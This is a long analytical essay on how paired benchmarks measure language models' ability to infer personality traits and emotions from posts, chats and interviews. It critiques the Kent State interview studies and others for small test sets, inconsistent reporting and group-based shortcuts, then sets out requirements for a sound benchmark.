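Photographs contain much less information than conversations, so these figures are only a rough guide for models that read text. A closer comparison is how well friends' and relatives' ratings of a person match that person's own. Wright and colleagues say their models equalled or exceeded this benchmark, among others. The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what's on your mind*, goes further and suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do.

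The study can't establish that. According to the press release, the researchers didn't test the models against judgements by the participants' own friends or family. The comparison relies on agreement figures from other research, with other people and possibly other questionnaires. A direct test would have friends and models rate the same people. Even then, a higher correlation with self-reports wouldn't prove that the model's ratings were more accurate. If a sister correctly rates her brother as less patient than he claims to be, her agreement with his questionnaire will be lower.

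### Posts written for a study

Researchers often can't get the text they want, so they ask volunteers to write it. Bagdon, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Donate or Create?*, tested how this affects emotion benchmarks. In one version of their study, people in the United Kingdom and Ireland recalled an event that had made them feel a given emotion, such as disgust, and wrote a social-media post about it. In another, they found a real post of their own about such an event and donated it. A third, smaller group submitted their five most recent posts, whatever the emotion. All posts had text and an image, and participants supplied the emotion labels for their own posts.

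The created posts were 26% longer than the donated ones and 51% longer than the recent ones. They also described more typical causes of each emotion. On a five-point scale, people rated the events in created posts about a third of a point more intense than those in donated posts. Some people reacted to a specific news item in their recent posts, but nobody did in the created ones. Joy was the strongest emotion, or tied for strongest, in 79% of the recent posts. The donated collection has equal numbers of joyful, fearful and disgusted posts, so even it doesn't represent what people usually share.

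The researchers then tested how well models could identify the emotion from the text alone. The scores are F1 scores.

| Model | Tested on created posts | Tested on donated posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on created posts | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned on donated posts | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Zero-shot | 0.61 | 0.45 |

All three models did better on created posts, including the one trained on donated posts. A benchmark made only of created posts would therefore have overstated how well the models handle genuine ones. The source of the training posts made almost no difference to accuracy on donated posts. Bagdon and colleagues recommend created posts for developing models and genuine ones for testing them.

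These were small models that the team could run on its own computers, and each test set had only 150 posts. Some of the gap may also come from the labels. People who couldn't find a post about disgust may have donated one that was mainly about anger. In the third group, most posts about negative emotions or surprise carried more than one emotion. A model that answered "anger" for such a post could lose credit even though its answer was reasonable.

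Far more people declined to take part when the study asked for their real posts, often for privacy reasons, and those who agreed were younger and more likely to be students. The sample of writers may therefore have been less representative, even though the writing itself was more so.

### The model, the text or the criterion

A weak correlation with self-reports can mean that the model infers the trait poorly, that the text contains little information about it, or that the questionnaire measures it poorly. The chatbot experiment gives the clearest evidence that the text matters. The model and questionnaire were the same throughout, and random assignment made the groups comparable, yet the average correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.44 when the bot asked better questions. Some of this rise may have come from talking about oneself just before filling in the questionnaire, which could make the answers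 more consistent with the conversation. Adding more text of the same kind seems to help less. In the Facebook data, most correlations came close to their maximum well before the model had read all 200 posts.

Accuracy also depends on the model. When Chawota and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways, zero-shot models did worst and fine-tuned models did best, so the zero-shot models had missed some of the available information. On Facebook posts, GPT-4 scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 (0.31 against 0.27), but the difference wasn't statistically significant for any single trait. Newer models may extract more information from the same posts, but they are still limited by what the writers included.

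Chawota and colleagues also trained models to predict direct evaluations of the written answers instead of the writers' self-reports. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.83 with the evaluations. Models can evidently learn to find most of what a reader finds in such answers, which suggests that much of the remaining disagreement with self-reports comes from the difference between what people write and how they rate themselves. As with crowd labels, this agreement doesn't show that the readers were right about the writers.

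Random error in the questionnaire explains less. The Italian Facebook users' questionnaire was short and noisy, with a Cronbach's alpha as low as 0.32 for agreeableness, but correcting for this raised the correlations only from 0.13–0.23 to 0.18–0.31. Yang and Li used a much more reliable questionnaire, with alphas of at least 0.82. Perfect estimates of the traits could have correlated about 0.9 with it, but the average correlation for their best method was only 0.26.

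Lasting errors in how people see themselves are harder to rule out, because a reliable questionnaire records them as consistently as the truth. Apart from that uncertainty, the text is the best-supported explanation for weak results from ordinary posts and chats, followed by the model and then, usually, random questionnaire error. The interviews that Zhu and colleagues studied are harder to explain, because people talked about their own lives and the zero-shot correlations were still weak.

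## Interviews paired with self-reports: the Kent State benchmark

Researchers at Kent State University in Ohio recorded the interviews for five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress. Jianfeng Zhu, a computer scientist there, and several colleagues combined them into a *paired benchmark*, in which each person supplies both natural language and a validated measure of what the model has to infer. The group has published a series of papers on this data since January 2025. Models that received only instructions barely predicted speakers' self-reports, a result that holds up fairly well under scrutiny. A fine-tuned model predicted two traits far better than other models did from Facebook posts or chats, but its success may partly reflect which of the five studies a speaker took part in.

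### The people and the questions

Zhu and colleagues list the five groups in their October 2026 article: 103 active-duty firefighters, 61 people with multiple sclerosis, 254 adults who had been through an injury or traumatic event, 84 first-year college students and 53 adults from the community. Of these 555 people, 518 completed the BFI-10.

*Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models*, the supplement to a December 2025 journal article, contains a sample set of questions. Interviewers first asked the person to list everything they had done the day before, from waking up to going to bed. They then asked what it was like to deal with a particular difficulty, such as a stressful job or a chronic illness, and how the person was coping. The remaining questions were about a bad event and a good one from the past two weeks or so. People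 could speak for up to three minutes on each question.

Interviewers asked three to five questions, depending on the study, and adapted them to the group. Firefighters, for example, described their work and recalled a frightening incident.

The transcripts average 2,955 words and range from 387 to 7,143. Five three-minute answers take 15 minutes, so the longest transcript would require about 476 words a minute, far faster than people talk. Either some people went well over the limit or the count includes the interviewer's words.

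The Kent State benchmark is a clearly better test of reading personality from speech than crowd labels or synthetic essays. The speakers are real people aged 18 to 89 who talk at length about their own lives, and the benchmark compares predictions with their own numerical self-report scores. The interviews are less like everyday conversation than the phrase "real-world conversations" in two of the papers' titles suggests, because interviewers followed a script and people answered in short monologues.

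### Results without training

*Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), the group's initial pilot, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 102 people, 94% of them men. The correlations between the models' trait ratings and the participants' self-reports ranged from −0.09 to 0.19. With so few people, the margin of error is about ±0.19, so none of the correlations clearly differs from zero.

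The researchers nevertheless drew an optimistic conclusion from the pilot, because they relied mainly on the gap between the models' average rating and the average self-report. They reported that models did better when they first estimated the ten questionnaire items and then calculated the traits from those. But the gap shrank in only seven of ten comparisons and grew in the other three. For GPT-4o's extraversion ratings, which they described as improved, it grew from 0.51 to 0.60. A model can also achieve a small gap, like a low average error, without being able to tell people apart.

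The same problem affects the finding that GPT-4o mini was more sensitive to people with depressive symptoms. Its average neuroticism rating differed from self-reports by 0.61 points for people with symptoms and 0.92 points for people without. If people with symptoms rated themselves as more neurotic, a model that gave everyone the same middling score could produce this pattern.

Zhu and colleagues ran a better test on the full dataset in the December 2025 article, giving the transcripts to GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. The highest correlation for any questionnaire item was 0.27, for GPT-4.1 mini's estimates of "tends to be lazy". All four models had correlations slightly below zero on "is outgoing, sociable". The table shows the results for whole traits and the intraclass correlation among the three models other than GPT-5 mini.

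| Trait | Correlation with self-reports, four models | Agreement among three models |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.04 to 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Neuroticism | −0.10 to 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Openness | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Extraversion | −0.11 to 0.04 | 0.54 |

With 518 people, the margin of error is about 0.09, so conscientiousness is the only trait that all four models predicted better than chance. The models' scores also matched each other much more closely than they matched the speakers' self-ratings. On neuroticism, the models gave similar scores to the same people, so they evidently used some of the same cues, but those cues were almost unrelated to how the speakers rated themselves.

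The published figures for repeated runs make the models look somewhat more consistent than they are. In their July 2025 preprint, Zhu and colleagues ran each of 50 transcripts three times and reported the intraclass correlation for the average of the three runs. For the item "has few artistic interests", this correlation was 0.61, which corresponds to about 0.34 for a single run. For the five traits, it was at least 0.81, which corresponds to at least about 0.59 for a single run.

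They also tested shorter transcripts. With only the first 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words, they rose to 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and full transcripts did no better. The improvement may come from a change in topic rather than the added length, because the first 100 words cover little more than the start of the previous day, while the first 1,000 probably reach the person's main difficulty.

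### A sociable week

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings often reflected temporary states rather than lasting traits. Their example is a woman who had just been through a week of sorority recruitment, with long days of group events and dinners with friends. GPT-5 mini rated her extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, while her own answers gave a score of 2.0. The model's stated reasons were her frequent socialising, talkative style and obvious pleasure in being part of the group.

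Recruitment week would make almost anyone look outgoing. GPT-5 mini noted that the week's events strongly affected her behaviour and mood and that its scores were provisional, but it still gave her one of the highest scores available.

The interview questions make this mistake more likely. Interviewers ask about yesterday, a current difficulty and two recent events, which bring out states, but they don't ask about a normal month. The Kent State studies were about coping with stress, so the interviewers had no reason to use trait-specific questions like those that helped Chawota and colleagues.

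The example shows how the mistake can happen, but not how often. The model was also wrong about the same woman's agreeableness (4.0 against 2.0) and conscientiousness (3.0 against 1.5), and a busy social week explains those errors less well.

### Prompts, item labels and missing words

The papers from 2025 contain several inconsistencies. The most important concerns *chain-of-thought* prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before it answers. Zhu and colleagues found that it didn't make the trait scores more accurate. But the two prompts the July preprint gives for this comparison are nearly identical. Both tell the model to summarise the emotional tone, identify cues to each trait, and justify its scores in two or three sentences before giving them. If the researchers used those prompts, their comparison couldn't show whether step-by-step reasoning helps.

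The journal supplement gives a different zero-shot prompt, which only asks for five scores. Yet the results for GPT-4.1 mini are the same in both versions, so one publication probably contains the wrong prompt. Llama's results suggest the error is in the preprint. Its correlation for conscientiousness fell from 0.22 with the zero-shot prompt to −0.02 with the step-by-step one. Agreement among the models also fell, from 0.54–0.76 to 0.11–0.34. Two nearly identical prompts would be unlikely to produce such large differences.

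If the supplement is right, there is some evidence that this kind of prompt doesn't help GPT-4.1 mini, whose correlation for conscientiousness was 0.25 without it and 0.24 with it. The comparison is less informative for GPT-5 mini and the DeepSeek model, because both are reasoning models that work through intermediate steps even when not prompted to. Zhu and colleagues also point out that they tried only one generic template.

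The preprint's results table mislabels the fifth questionnaire item as "is full of energy", although the prompt correctly gives it as "has few artistic interests". The explanation given there for the poor result, that people don't always convey enthusiasm openly, therefore refers to a question that the BFI-10 doesn't contain. All four models had negative correlations on this item (−0.18 for Llama). The dataset may have stored people's answers to it in reversed form, though this is only an inference.

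According to the preprint, the researchers also removed punctuation, changed everything to lower case and cut repeated words and fillers before giving the transcripts to the models. The journal article adds that they removed common English words using a standard list from NLTK, a programming library. That list includes "I", "not" and "very", so "I was not very happy about it" would become "happy". The processed text would lose the meaning of many sentences, as well as habits of speech that might reveal personality.

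The models probably didn't all read text in this form. In its comments on the student, GPT-5 mini mentions her "umm"s and self-corrections and quotes a phrase full of common words, "nervous the first time we hung out", so it must have had something close to the original transcript. The results for GPT-4.1 mini also match across the two papers, although only one mentions removing common words.

Scoring also changed between the preprint and the journal article. GPT-4.1 mini's correlations stayed the same, but the share of people whose openness it categorized correctly as low, moderate or high rose from 42% to 49%. The stated rule for self-reports counts 1 to 2 as low, 3 as moderate and 4 to 5 as high, so it doesn't cover someone who averages 2.5 or 3.5 over a trait's two items. The two versions also attribute the same results on transcript length to different models, GPT-4o mini in the preprint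 and GPT-4.1 mini in the journal article.

These inconsistencies make the details hard to trust, but they probably don't explain the weak correlations. In the October 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues kept the transcripts as conversations, including the interviewer's questions, and used slightly revised prompts, but GPT-5 mini still did poorly. Random error in the questionnaire can't explain the weak correlations either, even for openness, where Cronbach's alpha was only 0.429.

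### The fine-tuned model

The 2026 study compared such prompting with several kinds of training. The most successful was full fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 mini, which trained the model on transcripts paired with the speakers' five trait scores so that it learned to produce the scores itself. The researchers trained it twice with the same settings. They also used *encoders*, models that turn a whole transcript into a long list of numbers, and fitted a simple statistical formula to predict the trait scores from those numbers. The best encoder was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The last three columns of the table give correlations with self-reports.

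| Trait | Self-reports, mean (SD) | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two runs) | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 2.74 (1.30) | 0.158 | 0.686, 0.718 | 0.568 |
| Agreeableness | 2.63 (1.13) | 0.067 | 0.626, 0.631 | 0.531 |
| Neuroticism | 2.93 (1.23) | −0.026 | 0.422, 0.403 | 0.249 |
| Extraversion | 3.03 (1.09) | −0.092 | 0.389, 0.172 | 0.250 |
| Openness | 3.35 (0.63) | −0.034 | −0.085, −0.138 | 0.060 |

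Two older models, RoBERTa and Llama 2, improved much less when the researchers trained only a small set of weights added to each model. RoBERTa's best result was 0.352, for conscientiousness, and Llama 2's was 0.329, for agreeableness. On openness, where the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini failed completely, RoBERTa reached about 0.26.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that interviews contain information about personality, but that models need training on validated questionnaires to turn it into accurate scores. They also suggest that the structure of the interviews may have made zero-shot inference harder, since Wright and colleagues had more success with spontaneous thoughts and video diaries.

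That interpretation is reasonable, but a correlation of 0.718 is surprisingly high. Correcting for random error in the questionnaire implies a correlation of about 0.86 with people's true conscientiousness. To achieve this, a model would have to learn nearly everything the questionnaire measures from a short interview about stress, using about 400 examples.

### One small test set

The researchers trained on 80% of the 518 people and tested on the other 20%, about 104 people. With a test set this small, the 95% confidence interval for 0.718 is about 0.61 to 0.80. Even the low end is far above GPT-5 mini's 0.158, so chance alone can't explain the gap. Smaller differences, such as the one between the two runs on extraversion, are much less certain. Both runs used the same split, so the second run shows how much the results vary with randomness in training, but not how they would change with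 other people in the test set.

The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning isn't entirely like for like, because it uses two different models, and GPT-5 mini's figures appear to cover all 518 people while the fine-tuned model's cover only the test set. A fairer comparison would test GPT-4.1 mini on the same 104 transcripts before and after fine-tuning. The improvement would probably still be large, since GPT-4.1 mini's zero-shot correlation for conscientiousness in the 2025 article was 0.25.

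The study's results changed between versions, which is harder to explain. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the manuscript, reported that every correlation was below 0.26. It didn't include the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, but it did include one of the same encoders, text-embedding-3-small, with the same kind of statistical formula and the same 80/20 split. That encoder's correlations were 0.070 for conscientiousness and 0.119 for agreeableness, compared with 0.476 and 0.448 in the 2026 article.

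A different random choice of test speakers is unlikely to account for this. On a test set of 104, the margin of error runs from −0.12 to 0.26 for 0.070, and from 0.31 to 0.61 for 0.476. Something else probably changed, such as the text the encoder read or how the researchers matched transcripts to scores. They may have corrected a mistake. The published article doesn't explain the cause, which matters because the fine-tuned model's high correlations appear only in the later version.

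### The speaker's group as a shortcut

Fine-tuning may have taught the model to recognise which group a speaker belonged to, which would be easy. In one published excerpt, a man says he has been a firefighter since 2008, and patients with multiple sclerosis and first-year college students are likely to identify themselves in the same way. Even with the interviewer's words removed, people's answers often reveal the question.

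If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, a model can give each speaker the average for their group and score well without judging anybody's personality. When a model does only this, its correlation with self-reports depends on how widely scores vary within groups compared with the whole sample:

r = √(1 − (SD within groups)² / (SD overall)²)

The overall SD for conscientiousness is 1.30. If the SD within groups were 0.90, this shortcut would give a correlation of 0.72. The overall SD for agreeableness is 1.13, and if the SD within groups were 0.88, the correlation would be 0.63. These correlations almost exactly match the fine-tuned model's results. The within-group SDs are assumptions chosen to show what the shortcut would require, not published values.

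Several findings fit this explanation. The researchers trained the formula for text-embedding-3-small on increasing numbers of people, from 82 to 414, and tested it on the same speakers each time. The average correlation across traits fell from 0.312 with 82 people to 0.267 with 414, and the correlation for conscientiousness fell from 0.581 to 0.476. Learning subtle signs of personality should take many more examples than the few needed to tell firefighters from students.

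The pilot's 102 participants were probably the firefighters, judging by their number and the share of men. Within that single group, the zero-shot correlations for conscientiousness were −0.06 and −0.02, whereas all four models had clearly positive correlations in the pooled data. These results also hint that part of the pooled correlation came from differences between groups, but they are only suggestive because the pilot used different models and a small sample.

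However, the formula's penalty against overfitting stayed the same for every sample size, which Zhu and colleagues suggest may partly explain why more data didn't help. Llama 2's correlation for conscientiousness was close to zero after training, although the model should have been able to recognise a firefighter. Its training may have failed for other reasons, since it did moderately well on agreeableness.

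The shortcut would also need very large differences between groups to explain the whole result. For conscientiousness, the differences would have to be as large as if half the speakers belonged to groups averaging 3.7 and the other half to groups averaging 1.8. Smaller differences could still account for part of the result. If a quarter of the variation lay between groups, knowing each speaker's group would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.50.

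Zhu and colleagues mention the mixture of groups only as a reason their findings may not apply equally to each population. The article's main results are for the pooled sample. It describes appendix tables of confidence intervals, descriptive statistics, reliability and training-set size, but none of accuracy within each group.

### Unusually low and widely spread self-reports

The self-reports suggest that the groups may differ a great deal. People usually rate themselves above the middle of the scale on conscientiousness and agreeableness, which are flattering traits, but the averages here were 2.74 and 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores also vary very widely. Each person's score on a trait is the average of two items, so it can take nine values, from 1 to 5 in steps of a half. If all nine were equally common, the SD would be 1.29. The SD for conscientiousness was 1.30, so there must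 have been many very high and very low scores, as one would expect from a mixture of groups with different averages.

In the pilot, the models' average ratings of conscientiousness and agreeableness were within 0.35 points of the average self-reports. In the pooled data, the published errors imply that GPT-4.1 mini's ratings were too high by about 1 point for conscientiousness and about 1.2 points for agreeableness. The different models and prompts may explain some of this difference. But if the people in the pilot were the firefighters, the simplest explanation is that some of the other groups had much lower scores.

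Trauma and illness can affect how people see themselves, though a real difference of one or two points would be extraordinarily large. Alternatively, someone may have scored the questionnaire differently in one of the five original studies. For example, combining versions of the BFI-10 whose answer scales run in opposite directions would make careful people appear careless. Such a mistake in one or more groups would lower the averages, widen the spread and let a fine-tuned model predict scores much better by learning who belonged to which group.

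There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, and there is some evidence against it. About 400 of the 518 people scored high on "has an active imagination", which would be unlikely if the scale were reversed for a large group. On a reversed scale, the student from recruitment week would score 4.0 on both extraversion and agreeableness, close to GPT-5 mini's ratings of 4.5 and 4.0. But her neuroticism would be 1.5, which fits poorly with her calling recruitment "super stressful".

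Outside researchers can't easily check whether the model distinguishes people within a group, because the dataset isn't public for privacy reasons, according to the 2025 article. Zhu and colleagues could check with their existing data by publishing each group's average scores and the fine-tuned model's correlation within each group. A test set of 104 contains only about 20 firefighters, so they would need to repeat the training with different people held out each time, or hold out a whole group. If the model's predictions still separate conscientious firefighters from careless ones, it has learned something about individuals.

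## What a sound paired benchmark would require

Further analysis could settle some of the doubts about the Kent State results, but it can't add a longer questionnaire or a second opinion on each speaker. A team building a new paired benchmark has to plan for both before it records anyone. Each decision limits the later ones, so the team should first decide what claim it wants the scores to support, then choose the people, the questions and the criteria. It should also decide how to divide and score the data before it sees any results.

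### A claim that the data could contradict

"Language models can infer personality" is too vague to test, because some model will manage it for some trait in some text. A better claim is that a model can read a 30-minute interview with an American adult and judge the person's conscientiousness about as well as a friend can. To test that, researchers would have to interview American adults of all ages and ask their friends to rate their conscientiousness.

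Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define what they are measuring, state what they leave out, and score each component separately. In their review, 78.2% of benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. A Big Five benchmark should therefore report five separate results, since an average over the traits could hide a complete failure on openness.

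The choice of metric also depends on the claim. If a clinic only wants to decide which patients to call first, the model has to rank them correctly. If it wants to compare a patient with published norms, the model's scores also have to be at the right level, which a correlation doesn't measure.

### People and situations

The team should recruit participants from the population its claim describes. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of how to do this and how hard it is. In this Stanford study, an AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the participants then filled in questionnaires and played economic games for real money. The researchers tested whether a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the study) could predict each person's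 answers and choices from the interview. They set quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and political party. Even so, only 2.3% of participants hadn't finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and this was one of the groups the model predicted least accurately.

A benchmark should include several cohorts, such as patients, students and office workers, because a model that works for one may fail for another. All cohorts should answer the same core questions, so that a model can't identify the group from the topic.

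Each person should also provide text from at least two occasions, so that one unusually sociable week isn't mistaken for a trait, and from more than one situation if the claim is broad. With two interviews a month apart, researchers can check whether the model gives the same person similar scores both times. The Stanford participants repeated the questionnaires and games after two weeks, but not the interview, so researchers can't tell from their data whether a different interview would have led to different predictions.

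### How many people

For a correlation r measured on n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × (1 − r²) / √n

At r = 0.30, a typical result for personality, the numerator of the margin formula is about 1.78. A margin of ±0.05 therefore requires (1.78 / 0.05)², or about 1,270 people, and halving that margin would require four times as many. The 518 people in the Kent State data give a margin of about ±0.08, and the 104 in its test set give about ±0.17.

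The model must not have been trained on the scores of any of the 1,270 participants. With the usual 80/20 split, the team would need 6,350 participants to have that many in the test set. Cross-validation requires far fewer. The team divides participants into five parts, trains on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until everyone has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on them. Zero-shot models need no training data, so the team can test them on every participant.

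Some people will also drop out. Of the 1,458 people the recruitment firm counted as finishing the first stage of the Stanford study, 72% completed the retest. At that rate, a team would need about 1,760 people to finish the first stage to get complete data from 1,270.

### Questions that don't give the answer away

The best-known warning about interview data comes from DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews designed to help detect depression and other distress. Each participant talked with Ellie, an animated character, and completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. A hidden person controlled Ellie and chose from 191 set phrases, such as "could you tell me more about that?"

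In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained some models on only the participants' words and others on only those of Ellie, the interviewer. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.85 with the participants' words and 0.88 with Ellie's, so it could identify depressed people without reading anything they had said. It relied on a few questions in the second half of the interview. When someone said they had been diagnosed with depression, Ellie would often ask whether they still went to therapy, and the model learned to detect that question.

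The shortcut leads to a real fact about the person, since a past diagnosis is relevant to current depression, but it depends on the interviewer's habits. A model that has learned the shortcut may fail with an interviewer who asks everyone about therapy, or with a diary, which has no interviewer.

A follow-up, *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026), repeated the comparison on two more collections: E-DAIC, an extension of DAIC-WOZ in which Ellie was fully automatic, and ANDROIDS, which has interviews with 116 Italians. It used two models, a network of words and documents (GCN) and a language model for long texts (Longformer). The table gives F1 scores. The development data are the interviews the researchers used to choose each model's settings.

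| Interviews | Model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | GCN | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development data | GCN | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development data | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test data | GCN | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test data | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
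| E-DAIC, test data | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The test results are more mixed than the development results. On the DAIC-WOZ test data, Longformer did better with the participants' words than with the interviewer's, so the interviewer's questions don't always reveal the answer. GCN's scores fell by 0.26 from development to test with either speaker's words, which shows how misleading results can be on the 35 interviews used to choose a model's settings. Transcription may also have added clues. In E-DAIC, the automatic transcripts of Ellie, the interviewer, include "Thanks for watching!", which she is unlikely to have said.

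Watawana and colleagues suggest giving models only the participant's turns. A benchmark should do that in its main test and publish the interviewer-only score beside it. Since answers can still reveal the questions, the interviewer should also ask everyone the same main questions and shouldn't know anyone's questionnaire scores. Follow-up questions can vary, since they help people say more. The Stanford interviewer had 99 scripted questions and added about 82 follow-ups per person, but the questionnaires couldn't have guided it because participants hadn't filled them in yet.

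The questions should invite stories that bear on the traits, as earlier studies of prompts suggest, without repeating the questionnaire. In *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) recommend asking for a moment when the person felt inspired by art instead of asking "Do you value artistic, aesthetic experiences?", which is nearly a questionnaire item and tends to get a yes or no. Their 357 participants answered 32 questions in about 34 minutes. Seven models not trained on these data then predicted the participants' answers to a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, with average correlations of 0.43 to 0.52. These correlations are far better than the zero-shot results at Kent State, although the people and the questionnaire also differed.

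Researchers should also check for overlap between the interview and test questions after writing them. Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairings of their interview questions with questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and backgrounds. They removed 27 survey questions that the interview had effectively covered, such as whether the person's mother had worked for pay. Participants had still directly stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews. For personality, researchers could report a second score after removing every sentence in which people describe their own traits ("I'm very organised"). The difference between the two scores would show how much the model relies on these self-descriptions.

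### Criteria for lasting traits

A trait benchmark needs four kinds of evidence about each person, because each has faults that the others can help to expose.

A *long questionnaire* reduces random error and covers more of each trait. The 60-item BFI-2 has twelve items per trait, four for each of three facets, while the BFI-10 has two per trait. Using the BFI-2 instead of the BFI-10 adds only a few minutes to a half-hour interview.

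A *retest* shows how consistently people answer. Two weeks is a reasonable gap, long enough for people to forget many of their answers and short enough that few traits will have changed. Because real changes in people also make their answers less consistent, the result is a lower bound on reliability, as *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out for surveys of opinion.

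Under the attenuation formula, a retest correlation of 0.80 limits a model's correlation with people's answers to about 0.89, though researchers often treat 0.80 itself as the limit. A correlation of 0.82 is therefore very good, but it doesn't show that the model surpasses people's knowledge of themselves.

*Ratings by people who know the participant* help separate personality from self-image. Friends and relatives make mistakes too, but not always the same ones as the participant. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which self-ratings and other people's ratings of the Big Five correlated at 0.36 on average. In their own field test, doctoral students who had only read the interviews reached the same figure. Such readers are useful for comparison with a model, but they can't replace friends because they know only what is in the transcript.

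Suppose a model's estimates correlate 0.40 with self-reports, and self-reports correlate 0.36 with friends' ratings. If the model has learned only what people report about themselves, its estimates should correlate about 0.40 × 0.36, or 0.14, with friends' ratings. A correlation of 0.30 would mean the model had also picked up something that friends notice and the questionnaire misses. The team should therefore keep the two criteria separate instead of averaging them. Having two or more friends rate each person would also show how much friends agree with each other.

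*Behaviour* is the hardest data to collect, but it can contradict all the other data. In the Stanford study, interviews and questionnaires improved predictions of attitudes and personality but not of choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 when the model had a person's interview and questionnaire answers, 0.27 when it had only demographic facts, and 0.28 when researchers predicted the group's average choice for everyone. People's choices differed by 0.21 when they were tested again two weeks later, so the predictions had room to improve.

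The games may measure something other than the traits people talk about, and each records only one choice, so a benchmark should add up many small actions. For conscientiousness, the team could record whether participants complete ten short tasks on time over a month. Wang and colleagues asked participants how often they help coworkers or break rules at work. This is easier, but the answers are also self-reports and may be distorted in the same way as answers to the personality questionnaire.

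### Criteria for passing states

A questionnaire about someone's usual mood can't show what they felt while telling a particular story, so a benchmark for emotion needs reports from close to the moment. *Modeling emotion in complex stories* (Ong, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Stanford Emotional Narratives Dataset, which has such reports from speakers and matching judgements from observers.

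Participants spoke alone to a camera for as long as they liked about the most positive and most negative events of their lives. Later in the same session, they watched their recordings and moved a slider between "very negative" and "very positive" to show how they had felt while speaking. The dataset has 193 clips from 49 people. About 20 online observers per clip used the same kind of slider to show how they thought the speaker felt.

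Ong and colleagues released both the speakers' ratings of their own emotions and the observers' ratings, but scored their models only against the observers' ratings. They argued that speakers know how the story will end and can sense their own bodies, while a computer has access only to what an outsider can see and hear. This difference is a good reason not to expect perfect scores against self-reports, but it doesn't show that the observers correctly judged what speakers felt. On the test clips, an observer's ratings had an average concordance of 0.50 with those of the other observers, and the best model reached 0.40. Both figures measure agreement about how speakers seemed to feel, so a benchmark of felt emotion should report them only for comparison.

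Watching a recording of oneself may also change the rating, as earlier work on acted conversations suggested. Rating each answer straight after giving it would be closer to the moment, but might change how people talk in the next one. The team could randomly assign half the participants to rate themselves after each answer and the rest to do so at the end, then measure how much the timing matters.

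### Splits and baselines

All the text from one person has to go in the same part of a split, or the model can learn to recognise the speaker. Ong and colleagues divided their clips this way, with 29 speakers for training, 10 for choosing settings and 10 for the final test. A benchmark with several cohorts should also hold out each cohort in turn, for example by training on everyone except the firefighters and then testing on the firefighters. If accuracy is much lower than with a random split, the model was relying on something specific to the groups it had seen.

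Holding out a cohort is a severe test because the new group may also talk about unfamiliar things. The team should therefore also report how well the model ranks people within each cohort. To combine these results, the team can subtract each cohort's average from both the model's estimates and the self-reports, then correlate what remains. This gives no credit to a model that assigns everyone their group's average. With 1,270 people in five equal cohorts, the margin of error within each cohort is about ±0.11, which is wide but small enough to detect a correlation of 0.30.

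The model should also beat simple predictions that don't require reading what the participant said in the interview. These include predictions based on age, sex and education, on cohort and topic, on word count, and on the interviewer's side of the conversation. The Stanford study has an unusually full set of comparisons. The table shows how often each method matched the participant's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

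| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on demographic facts and other survey answers | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned on demographic facts | 62.2% |
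| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned on interviews and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The Qwen model fine-tuned on demographic facts alone did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer, so the other Qwen model's 75.2% must come mainly from what people said about themselves. The Kent State researchers could run a similar check by training a model on only each speaker's group, age and sex.

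Demographic facts are a legitimate clue to personality. Older people tend to be more conscientious, and a friend's judgement may take that into account. But if a short demographic form predicts a trait as well as a model that reads the whole interview, there is no reason to record interviews.

### Choosing the scores in advance

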